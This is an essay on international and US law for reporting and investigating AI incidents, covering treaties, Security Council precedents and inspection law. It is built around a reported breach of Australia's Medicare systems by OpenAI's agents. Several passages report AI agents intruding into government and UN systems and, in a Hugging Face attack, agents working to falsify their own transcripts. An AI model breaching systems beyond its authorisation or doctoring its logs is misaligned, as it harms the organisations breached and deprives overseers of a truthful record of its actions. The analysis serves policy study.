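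The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It would let states share electronic evidence of the computer crimes it defines and of any other crime that carries at least four years in prison. But it too applies only to criminal matters, and it enters into force only after 40 states have ratified it. The United States did not sign when the convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

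Without a crime, Australia would have to rely on general international law. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, because Albania must have known they were there. Nothing suggests that the US government knew about the Medicare breach before OpenAI did. Australia could not get the logs from an international body either, because the UN's scientific panel may only ask for data and the United States could veto a Security Council order.

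Australia therefore depended on what OpenAI chose to tell it, as do other victims. OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties, including government bodies, and generally withholds their names when it needs to protect them, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Its agents also used aggressive tactics against a UN website, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI reveals another Australian government data breach caused by its AI agent*. OpenAI has the fullest list of those affected, and each government knows mostly about its own case.

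A 72-hour reporting deadline would have prevented only about a third of the delay in Australia's case. About twelve weeks passed between the breach and the notification, and OpenAI knew about the breach for roughly the last four. A deadline that started on discovery would have saved nearly all of those four weeks, but none of the first eight, when OpenAI had not noticed the breach. To shorten that period, the law would also have to make developers keep logs and check them.

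### Three duties that states already accept

Governments have agreed to report nuclear accidents, investigate air crashes and warn each other about outbreaks. The aviation rules are in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The health rules are the International Health Regulations (IHR), whose current version the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005 and has since amended.

| | Nuclear accidents | Aircraft accidents | Health emergencies |
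|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | An accident or serious incident involving a civil aircraft | Certain named diseases, or an event that meets two of four tests: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Notification with a minimum of delay; preliminary report in 30 days; final report within 12 months if possible | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
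| Content | Time, place, likely cause, size of the release, weather, protective measures | Details of the flight and casualties, then a full investigation report | Laboratory results, source of the risk, cases, deaths, measures taken |
| Verification | None, though affected states may ask questions | Other states with a link to the aircraft send representatives to the investigation | The WHO may ask about unofficial reports, but has no right of entry |
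| Ways out | Reporting weapons accidents is voluntary; a state can leave with a year's notice | A state can declare that its practice differs; military aircraft are exempt | A state can reject amendments or enter reservations within a fixed period |

The nuclear convention would be the easiest to copy, because states have to report only basic facts and nobody has a right to check them. The notifying state judges for itself whether a release could matter to other countries, and it may give information in confidence, which limits what the recipients can do with it. It can also opt out of the convention's procedure for taking disputes to court. An AI version could exempt military systems, much as the nuclear convention exempts nuclear weapons from the duty to notify.

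States can partly police the duty to report nuclear accidents because radiation crosses borders and instruments detect it. In 1986 Sweden knew that something had gone wrong before the Soviet Union disclosed it. By contrast, Australia's systems failed to detect an intruder in a government portal for twelve weeks. A state that stays silent about an AI incident therefore has a better chance of avoiding discovery.

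Aviation rules give other countries the best access to evidence. The state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the states where it was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative. The representatives can examine the wreckage, question witnesses through the investigation and receive copies of relevant documents. Any other state must provide the relevant information it has if the investigators ask for it.

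Under similar rules for AI, Australia would have led the Medicare investigation and the United States, as the state of design, would have sent a representative. Australia could also have demanded any relevant information that the US government had. But a crashed aircraft usually leaves its wreckage and flight recorders at the crash site, while most of the evidence about the Medicare agent was on OpenAI's computers. An AI annex would therefore have to oblige the developer's home state to secure such evidence and pass it on.

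Annex 13 also makes it easier for companies to be candid. Its investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and states must protect cockpit recordings and witness statements from most other uses. Developers would want the same protection for their agents' transcripts. The drawback is that Australia might have to promise not to use those transcripts to punish OpenAI.

Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state can avoid parts of Annex 13 simply by telling the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for civil aviation, how its own rules differ. Article 26 requires a state to hold an inquiry, but to follow ICAO's procedure only "so far as its laws permit". ICAO audits national investigation systems, but doesn't take over an investigation that a government is running badly. After Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020,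 Iran led the investigation, and about six months passed before it had the flight recorders read in France.

The health rules have the most useful procedure for a state that suspects something but cannot prove it. The WHO may use unofficial reports, such as news stories and messages from doctors, and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If it declines the WHO's offer to work together and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other states.

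An AI agency with this power could have helped Canada in 2026, when someone tried to break into Library and Archives Canada and apparently failed. According to Digital Trends, researchers thought the tactics closely resembled those of OpenAI's agents but had no proof that the company was responsible. The agency could have asked the US government whether the attempt came from an American developer, and it would have been entitled to a first answer the next day.

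Governments miss the deadlines in the International Health Regulations (IHR). The WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January. The IHR set no penalty for a late or incomplete answer. States can also withdraw. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026, which suggests that it would not welcome a similar agency for AI.

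The three regimes support the claim that states accept reporting before they accept inspection. They also suggest that states accept reporting because they can withhold a good deal of information. For AI, the best design would probably combine the reporting trigger and verification requests in the health rules with the access to evidence in the aviation rules. Access to evidence would be the hardest part to negotiate.

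### The US–China channel and Australia's plan

The United States has objected to international control of AI, but it has agreed to talk to China about accidents. Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel when they met in Washington in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). According to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, the White House called it a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November.

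Nuclear arms control is an encouraging precedent because it shows that rivals can agree to report accidents long before they trust each other enough to allow inspections. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. Sixteen years later they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let them inspect each other's missile bases. It's hard to say how much the first agreement contributed to the second, since relations had also improved a great deal under Mikhail Gorbachev.

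The 1971 agreement contained a duty to notify. The White House announcement, as AFP reported it, mentions no such duty, no deadline and no definition of an incident. Governments can easily ignore a channel that they have no duty to use. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A bilateral channel would also leave out other countries where incidents happen. If an OpenAI agent broke into another Australian portal, the United States would have no reason to use its channel to China, and neither government would have a duty to notify Australia.

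Australia has started by considering a reporting duty in its own law. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach, though it did not release the review's findings. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that agents cause, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting rule and set no start date, although some coverage described the duty as settled.

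The government also plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and companies that report on time can expect some protection from those penalties, according to HeadTopics. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

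That support is valuable, but it came after a public embarrassment. OpenAI later discovered a June breach of bushfire statistics in New South Wales and disclosed it within about two days. A company under this much scrutiny has good reason to report quickly, so a law matters more for companies under less scrutiny.

### What American companies have to report

A sceptic could object that a duty to share incident records would achieve little if companies did not have to report incidents to their governments. If the United States promised to share records of every serious AI incident it knew about, but companies told the government about very few, it could keep its promise while sharing almost nothing.

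US federal law does little to answer this. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it mainly covers attacks on their own systems. Listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors, again mostly those that harm the company. The October instruction from Trump's AI task force to report security incidents does not appear to rest on a statute that penalizes refusal.

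California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a more relevant law. Since January 2026, it has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

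The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Medicare breach injured nobody. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only dangers such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only other possibility is that a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, and in doing so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nothing OpenAI has published about the Medicare agent clearly fits that description, so OpenAI could plausibly have chosen not to report the breach to California.

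The Hugging Face attack fits California's law better, because agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts and some succeeded on a small scale. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Lawyers could still argue over whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

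Even when an incident is reportable, the company doesn't have to hand over its records. Its report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. An investigator would want the logs behind that description. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but it also requires companies to report incidents rather than hand over the underlying evidence.

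The California law also doesn't provide for sharing reports with foreign governments or international bodies. It lets state officials send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so Australia could not get one by filing a request.

The objection is therefore correct about current American law. It is weaker against a well-drafted treaty, because a treaty can oblige governments to collect information as well as share it. The IHR require states to build the capacity to detect outbreaks, and the Chicago Convention requires them to investigate crashes. An AI treaty could require each party to make developers keep their agents' logs, search them for intrusions and report what they find. European governments would have less to change, because the EU's AI Act already contains a reporting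 duty.

The United States would need a new federal statute to do this. Congress would have to define an incident broadly enough to include a breach like Australia's, where an agent took files but hurt nobody, and authorise officials to send the evidence abroad. Supporters think Congress might agree because neither step would require a foreign inspector to enter an American laboratory.

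## Whether frontier AI counts as a threat to the peace, and whether the Council would say so

The Security Council could order access without waiting for Congress, but only if it found a threat to the peace and no permanent member vetoed the order. The legal standard for that finding is loose enough that the Council could probably apply it to a serious AI accident. Avoiding a veto would be harder, because the United States and China, which would have to give the most access, can each block the order.

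### How far the Council has stretched the phrase

The UN Charter does not define "threat to the peace", and the Council has used its wide discretion to apply the phrase to much more than armed conflict.

An early example followed the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Britain and the United States accused two Libyan agents and asked Libya to surrender them, disclose what it knew and give access to witnesses and documents. Libya did not comply. In resolution 748 (1992), the Council determined that Libya's failure to respond fully to these requests, together with its failure to show that it had renounced terrorism, was itself a threat to the peace, and decided that Libya must comply. Ten members voted in favour and five, including China, abstained. The bombing was more than three years old by then, so the Council was reacting mainly to Libya's withholding of suspects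 and evidence.

The Council went further in September 2014, when Ebola was spreading through West Africa. In resolution 2177, it determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak constituted a threat to international peace and security. All fifteen members voted in favour and 134 countries co-sponsored the text. The Council had never before described a health problem this way, according to The Global Observatory, a website of the International Peace Institute. It still tied the outbreak to conflict, fearing that Ebola would cause unrest and undo the progress that Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had made in building peace. The presidents of all three countries had written to the UN to ask for help.

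The Ebola finding did not lead to any orders. The full text, in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), contains the finding in its preamble and never mentions Chapter VII. In the numbered paragraphs the Council "encourages", "calls on" and "urges", and it "decides" only to keep the matter on its agenda. It encouraged states to share data with the World Health Organization "in accordance with applicable law", so a government whose law forbade sharing could refuse. Resolution 2177 is therefore a good precedent for calling a disaster with no human enemy a threat to the peace, but not for making a state open its records.

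Death tolls don't determine which disasters the Council calls threats to the peace. Ebola had killed about 2,600 people when the Council called it one. Covid-19 had killed roughly 500,000 by July 2020, when the Council said in resolution 2532 only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace and security. That wording comes from Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which gives the Council much weaker powers. The Council took more than three months to agree on the resolution, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization.

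### Why the climate draft failed

In December 2021, Ireland and Niger asked the Council to adopt its first general resolution on climate change and security. Twelve members voted in favour, three more than the draft needed, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against and China abstained, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* records.

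Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) calls the draft resolution "a relatively modest text". The draft would have had the Secretary-General write a report within two years and include climate risks in the UN's plans for preventing conflict, and it would have given staff on peace missions some training. It described the effects of climate change as "a key risk" to peace, which is weaker than "threat to the peace", the term in Article 39. A total of 113 states co-sponsored it.

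The opponents worried about what might come next. Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) quotes Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, as saying that bringing climate to the Council and trying to use Chapter VII "might be very dangerous". In nearly identical letters to the other members, China, India and Russia argued that there was no clear scientific basis for equating climate change with security concerns. They added that the subject belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country has a seat, and that it was unfair for a few states to impose their view on the rest.

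A government that wanted to keep the Council from dealing with AI could reuse these letters with few changes. It could point out that scientists disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of frontier AI systems, that the General Assembly has already set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue in which every member can take part, and that the Council's fifteen members would be making rules for all 193 UN member states.

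Both texts had well over a hundred co-sponsors, so the level of support does not explain the different outcomes. Ebola was a single emergency in a few named countries that wanted the Council's help, and the finding placed no burden on the permanent members. Climate change is a permanent problem to which the largest economies contribute most, and they could imagine a later Council using the first resolution against them. The same is true of frontier AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, did leave the Council one way to address climate when he explained his abstention. He said it already did so under its agenda items on particular countries, and suggested that it continue.

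### Applying the test to AI

In September 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* concluded that AI's implications for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The Center partly blames the Council's design. The Council's founders had in mind identifiable actors whose conduct others could attribute to them, but AI involves private companies and systems that outsiders find hard to observe. The conclusion seems right, as no government appears to have proposed an Article 39 finding on AI or criteria for one. Lawyers must therefore argue from precedents, which support some AI cases much better than others.

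An accident that harms people in several countries best fits the idea of a threat to the peace. In the earlier example, State A refuses to release the logs after a runaway AI system shuts down its neighbours' hospital networks. The neighbours could ask the Council for help, as the West African presidents did, and the Council could treat the refusal as a threat in its own right, as it did with Libya's. The harm would already have happened, so the Council would not have to predict it. The Council could also limit its order to one event and one set of records, which would make it harder to accuse it of legislating for the world.

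A few cases suggest, though, that an AI accident would have to kill people before the Council took it seriously. Australia's Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the Council's record on cyberattacks suggests that it would have left both alone. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over an attack on its government's computer systems, and wrote to inform the Council. But Security Council Report found that governments that write such letters seldom invoke Article 39 or even ask for a meeting. When Georgia complained of a large attack on its courts, media and public institutions, the Council discussed it behind closed doors in March 2020 and produced no formal outcome. Lebanon did get a formal meeting in September 2024, after pagers and other devices exploded across the country and killed civilians.

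The Council would also need a state to which it could address an order. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Medicare breach. If a breach came from a modified copy of a model that anyone can download, investigators might never learn who was running it or where. The Council could still call the incident a threat to the peace, as it did with Ebola, but it wouldn't know whose records to demand.

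A government that hides a dangerous AI project seems at first to threaten the peace even more clearly, given the Council's response to Iraq and North Korea. Suppose satellite images and a defector's account indicate that a state is secretly training a model to design pathogens for its army. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons, and the Council has repeatedly called their spread a threat to the peace, so it would be fairly easy to defend finding such a threat here.

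Now suppose the secret model is general-purpose and the worry is that its developers are careless. No treaty in force limits how capable a model may be or says how carefully a state must train it. Article 39 doesn't require a breach of law, so the Council could still make the finding, but it has been gentler with alarming projects that broke no treaty. India and Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT, tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In resolution 1172, the Council unanimously condemned the tests and demanded that both countries stop testing, but it did not invoke Chapter VII, send inspectors or impose sanctions. Evidence would be a problem too. In February 2003 the United States showed the Council intelligence about Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and members would remember this if the evidence for a secret model were photographs of a windowless building with a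 large power supply.

Frontier AI development in general has the weakest claim to being a threat to the peace. Supporters of the claim would cite resolution 1540, in which the Council affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is such a threat wherever it occurs. They could also quote Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, who told the Council in September 2026 that it "faces an unprecedented threat", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the same meeting that some AI risks were serious enough to concern the Council and not only economy ministries, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

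But by 2004 most states had already renounced these weapons by treaty, and nerve agents have hardly any peaceful uses, whereas most governments want more AI. Council members broadly agree that misuse of AI could threaten international peace, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This is a weaker position than holding that building the systems is itself a threat. The climate draft is the closer precedent, and Russia vetoed it even though it asked for little more than reports and training.

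### What the Council has done about AI

The Security Council appears to have issued no resolution or presidential statement on AI. A presidential statement is normally not binding, and the Council's president reads it out after all fifteen members agree to it. In March 2026, Security Council Report found only one Council text on technology as a subject in its own right, an October 2024 presidential statement drafted by Switzerland. It concerns scientific developments in general. In it, members promised to take these developments into account more systematically, but later efforts to have the Secretary-General write analytical reports on them failed. News coverage of the Council's meetings since then mentions no new text.

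| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First formal meeting on AI, under the British presidency | Speeches |
| December 2024 | Formal meeting at the request of the United States | Speeches |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate under the South Korean presidency | Speeches |
| 31 December 2025 | Joint statement by Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece | A promise by four members to keep following the subject |
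| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue on practical uses of AI | No published outcome |
| 23 September 2026 | Meeting with the heads of AI companies, under the French presidency | Speeches |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate under the Latvian presidency | Speeches |

At the first of these meetings, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body that would run "mechanisms of monitoring and governance" for AI. He reminded members of this in December 2024 (*Secretary-General Tells Security Council That 'AI' Must Never Equal 'Advancing Inequality'*). The two bodies the General Assembly has created since then can study and discuss AI but can't monitor anyone.

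The American position changed sharply after the December 2024 meeting, which Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, chaired himself. Nine months later, under President Trump, Michael Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected international control of AI (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He repeated this in 2026. Russia questioned how AI, as an overarching theme, related to the Council's mandate at all, and it did not want the Council to pre-empt talks on cyber security and autonomous weapons elsewhere in the UN.

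Even the Council members interested in AI could agree on little in their joint statement of December 2025. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, the statement refers to the Council's primary responsibility for peace and commits its signatories to "remain seized" of what AI means for that responsibility, but takes no direct position on AI governance. Only four of the Council's fifteen members joined the statement, including one of the five permanent members.

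The meeting of 23 September 2026 came closest to addressing access. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted accurate and rapid reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier AI systems can do. All of this would require companies to show outsiders more than they do now, but in the published accounts none of the three men asked the Council to order it.

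Two months later, the discussion had largely returned to war. Latvia chose the theme "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change" for the November debate, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). Huế Ngày Nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026) reported that representatives of 85 states spoke. Guterres listed three main risks: military uses of AI, disinformation, and an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. He also asked for shared methods of verifying risks and for independent oversight, as Yeni Şafak reported, but he did not list the loss of control that had preoccupied the company heads in September.

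The number of meetings is weak evidence that the Council is moving towards a decision. Calling a meeting is a procedural matter on which no member has a veto, and each month's president can choose a subject, whereas a decision can pass only if no permanent member vetoes it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation sees more value in the meetings, arguing that members who keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" are helping to form customary international law. That may be true of autonomous weapons, the subject on which governments use the phrase most. It doesn't help with access, because hardly any government has told the Council that states have a duty to admit inspectors, let alone admitted any.

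### Why the veto matters more here than it did over Iraq

Resolution 687, the Council's first inspection order to Iraq, passed in April 1991 with twelve votes in favour. Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. All five permanent members supported it, which is not surprising, since none of them had to accept inspections themselves. Iraq had no veto, had invaded Kuwait and had just lost a war.

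With AI, a Council order would mainly target the permanent members, which can veto it. An order that exempted the United States and China to avoid their vetoes could reach only about a tenth of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, however strict its wording. A treaty without those two countries could reach at least as much.

In practice the Council's reach would probably be narrower, because permanent members also use the veto to protect their friends, as Russia often did for Syria. The United States might well veto a demand for access to a data centre in the Gulf that runs American models. That would leave only states with neither a veto nor a protector, and few of them train frontier AI systems.

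According to the Iranian agency Mehr News, Iran's representative, Gholamhossein Darzi, alleged to the Council that American forces had used AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, to analyse intelligence and choose targets when they attacked Iran in February 2026. If Iran asked the Council to order the United States to release the records of those systems, the United States, as a permanent member, could veto the request even if the other fourteen members supported it.

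Most opposition of this kind never appears in the voting records. In 2020 Germany and nine other Council members proposed a climate resolution, but it never came to a vote because China, Russia and the United States resisted it. The following year Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cyber security and dropped it after consulting the other members. Nobody has vetoed a resolution on access to AI, probably because nobody has thought it worth drafting one.

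Governments can change their positions when their leaders change. The United States resisted the climate text in 2020 but voted for a similar one in 2021, after Joe Biden had replaced Trump. A disaster can also change what a government thinks it needs from the Council. The United States pushed for resolution 1373 within weeks of the September 2001 attacks because it was the victim and wanted other governments to act. The most likely route to an AI access order is therefore an accident in which a system from a country without a veto kills people in a country that has one. An order would be much harder to get if an American or Chinese system killed people elsewhere.

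### The ways round a veto

Under Article 99 of the Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council's attention any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. He doesn't need a member's permission, and a formal letter would attract far more publicity than another briefing. But he can't make the Council act. Guterres invoked Article 99 over Gaza on 6 December 2023, for the first time since he took office in 2017. Two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire, although thirteen members had supported it. Guterres has already warned the Council about AI several times, so members would learn little from a letter. He also leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may not want to begin by confronting the United States.

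Under the "Uniting for Peace" procedure, any nine Council members can respond to a veto by calling an emergency session of the General Assembly. The vote is procedural, so no member can veto it. The Council did this in February 2022, over Russia's objection, after Russia had vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly then demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw its forces. Russia ignored the demand. The Assembly's resolution was not legally binding, although the invasion itself violated the Charter.

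The Assembly could well pass a resolution on AI access, since few states opposed the UN's scientific panel, although many of the panel's supporters might hesitate over inspections that could one day reach their own companies. But the resolution could only recommend that a state release its logs. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1962 advisory opinion on UN expenses that only the Council can order coercive action.

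The Assembly can also create its own investigative body. In December 2016, after Russian vetoes had kept the Council from acting on war crimes in Syria, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up a mechanism to collect and preserve evidence of those crimes. The mechanism gathered a great deal of material from other governments, civil society groups and witnesses abroad. But it had no right to enter Syria, and its head first visited Damascus in December 2024, after the Assad government had fallen. A similar body for AI could collect records from victims such as Hugging Face and the Australian government, which would improve on what the UN's scientific panel has now, but it would have no power to compel OpenAI to provide the rest.

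Finally, the Assembly can request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice under Article 96. It did this for climate change in March 2023, after efforts to act through the Council had failed. In July 2025 the Court advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system and to cooperate in doing so. The Assembly could ask a comparable question about AI, such as whether a state must warn its neighbours about a dangerous system and share evidence after an accident. The Court might well find some duty to warn, as it did in the *Corfu Channel* case.

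The Court is much less likely to recognise a right for international inspectors to enter a data centre, because the judges would have to find that right in existing law and states have not agreed to one. The Court's advice would also not be binding. South Africa ignored the 1971 opinion on Namibia and stayed there for almost nineteen more years.

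## Whether national law excuses a refusal

If a treaty or a Security Council decision obliges a state to let inspectors into a data centre, the state cannot use its own law as an excuse for refusing. But the company that runs the data centre can still refuse them entry, because the duty binds the state, not the company.

### Why a state cannot plead its own law

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. Without this rule, a parliament could cancel any treaty by passing a law that contradicted it. The American Society of International Law's guide for judges, *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), notes that the US Senate has never consented to the convention. But Article 27 is among the least controversial of the rules that the US government accepts as customary law. It also covers Security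 Council decisions, because the duty to carry them out comes from a treaty, the UN Charter.

Under a narrow exception in Article 46, a state can challenge its consent to a treaty if it gave that consent in "manifest" violation of a fundamental rule about who may conclude treaties. If a US president joined an AI inspection treaty without the Senate's approval, a later president who called the treaty invalid on that ground would probably fail, because presidents conclude many international agreements without a Senate vote and foreign governments can't easily tell which ones need it. The exception also doesn't cover laws that protect trade secrets or keep foreigners out of data centres, since those are not rules about making treaties.

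The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on breaches in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, completed in 2001. The rules are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Under Article 3, an act can be wrongful internationally even if national law permits it. Article 32 prevents a state from using its own law to avoid ending the breach or making reparation. Article 4 treats the conduct of legislatures, courts and regional governments as the conduct of the state. If Congress refused to pass an inspection law, or a Texas judge barred the inspectors, the United States would be responsible even if the president had tried to comply.

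A private company's refusal isn't automatically an act of the state, but the state's failure to overcome it can be a breach.

These rules do recognise some excuses, and a government that wanted to protect model weights would most likely plead necessity. Under Article 25, it would have to show that refusing was the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and that the refusal did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned. A general fear that inspectors might leak the weights would not be enough if they could test the model on the company's own computers. The plea would also fail if the state had helped cause the danger, perhaps by letting the company neglect its security.

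A state injured by an unlawful refusal may take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations towards the refusing state. Suppose State A has a treaty duty to give State B the logs of an AI accident and withholds them. B could stop sharing data it owes A under another agreement. B would normally have to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, keep its response in proportion to the injury, and resume sharing once A complied. It could not use force. Countermeasures give the EU some leverage over the United States but Fiji very little.

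### How the United States can be in breach while Texas obeys the law

In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans because American authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. One of them, José Ernesto Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush directed state courts to give effect to the ruling, but the Texas court refused. The US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

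The justices accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but the majority held that American courts could not enforce it without legislation. In Article 94 of the UN Charter, members undertake to comply with the International Court's judgments, and the majority read this as a promise that governments would act later. They also noted that the Charter's remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. They wrote that there would be "nothing to veto" if judgments automatically took effect in American courts.

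The majority in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) held that only Congress can turn an obligation that is not self-executing into domestic law, so President Bush's memorandum could not override Texas's rules of procedure. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, although the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States in July to stop the execution. The court found in *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004* (2009) that the United States had breached that order.

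An earlier case, *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), concerned a Security Council resolution. In 1971 the Council, with American support, called upon states to avoid dealings with South Africa that might entrench its control of Namibia. US officials later held talks with South Africa about importing seal furs from Namibia, even though the State Department had warned that approving the imports would break international obligations. A group that included Americans whom South Africa had kept out of Namibia sued to stop the talks. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the case. It held that the resolution was addressed to governments, gave individuals no rights that a court could enforce, and set a standard that was a matter for diplomacy.

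A resolution on AI could be much more specific, naming a data centre, listing the logs that inspectors wanted and setting a date. The judges in *Diggs* left open whether any Council resolution could be self-executing, so a lawyer for the inspectors could argue that this one was. But the argument looks weaker since *Medellín*, because Article 25 of the Charter, in which members "agree" to carry out Council decisions, also reads like a promise between governments.

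Congress can also pass a law that breaks an international obligation. The United States voted for UN sanctions on Rhodesia in 1966, and five years later Congress allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the same appeals court held that some of the objectors had a right to sue, but that it could not grant them relief because the later statute prevailed.

American judges try to interpret statutes in ways that avoid conflict with international agreements when the wording allows it. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's office in New York, although the United States had agreed with the UN to let invited missions operate there. A federal judge ruled the next year that the law did not apply to the PLO's UN mission, because Congress had not clearly stated that it meant to break the agreement. Judges could use the same approach to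 stop a vaguely worded secrecy law from blocking inspectors, but not to give inspectors a search power that Congress had never created.

### What Congress has already authorised

The UN Participation Act of 1945, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, is the closest thing the United States has to a general law for carrying out Security Council orders. When the Council decides on measures under Article 41, the president may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" economic relations and communications between the United States and foreign countries or their nationals. Anyone who wilfully evades the president's orders can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

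These are powers for imposing sanctions. A president could probably use them to investigate a foreign company that rented chips in Texas, because that is an economic relationship with a foreigner. Applying them to an American company training its own model on its own chips would be much harder, although a government lawyer might point out that the Act also includes the phrase "any property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Act has no provision for admitting inspectors. It also covers only Article 41 measures, so it would not apply to a Council decision made outside Chapter VII.

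For chemical weapons, Congress passed a separate law in 1998, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act. Its inspection rules, also in *Title 22*, require the US government first to ask for the consent of the owner, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner does refuse, the government needs a warrant. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that even workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses.

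For a routine inspection, the judge must issue an administrative warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the convention is in force, that the site has to report data and that the agency chose the site properly. The government doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, for which the government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the Act. An international agency could therefore approve a challenge inspection that an American judge then refused. The United States would be in breach of the convention even though the judge had applied American law correctly.

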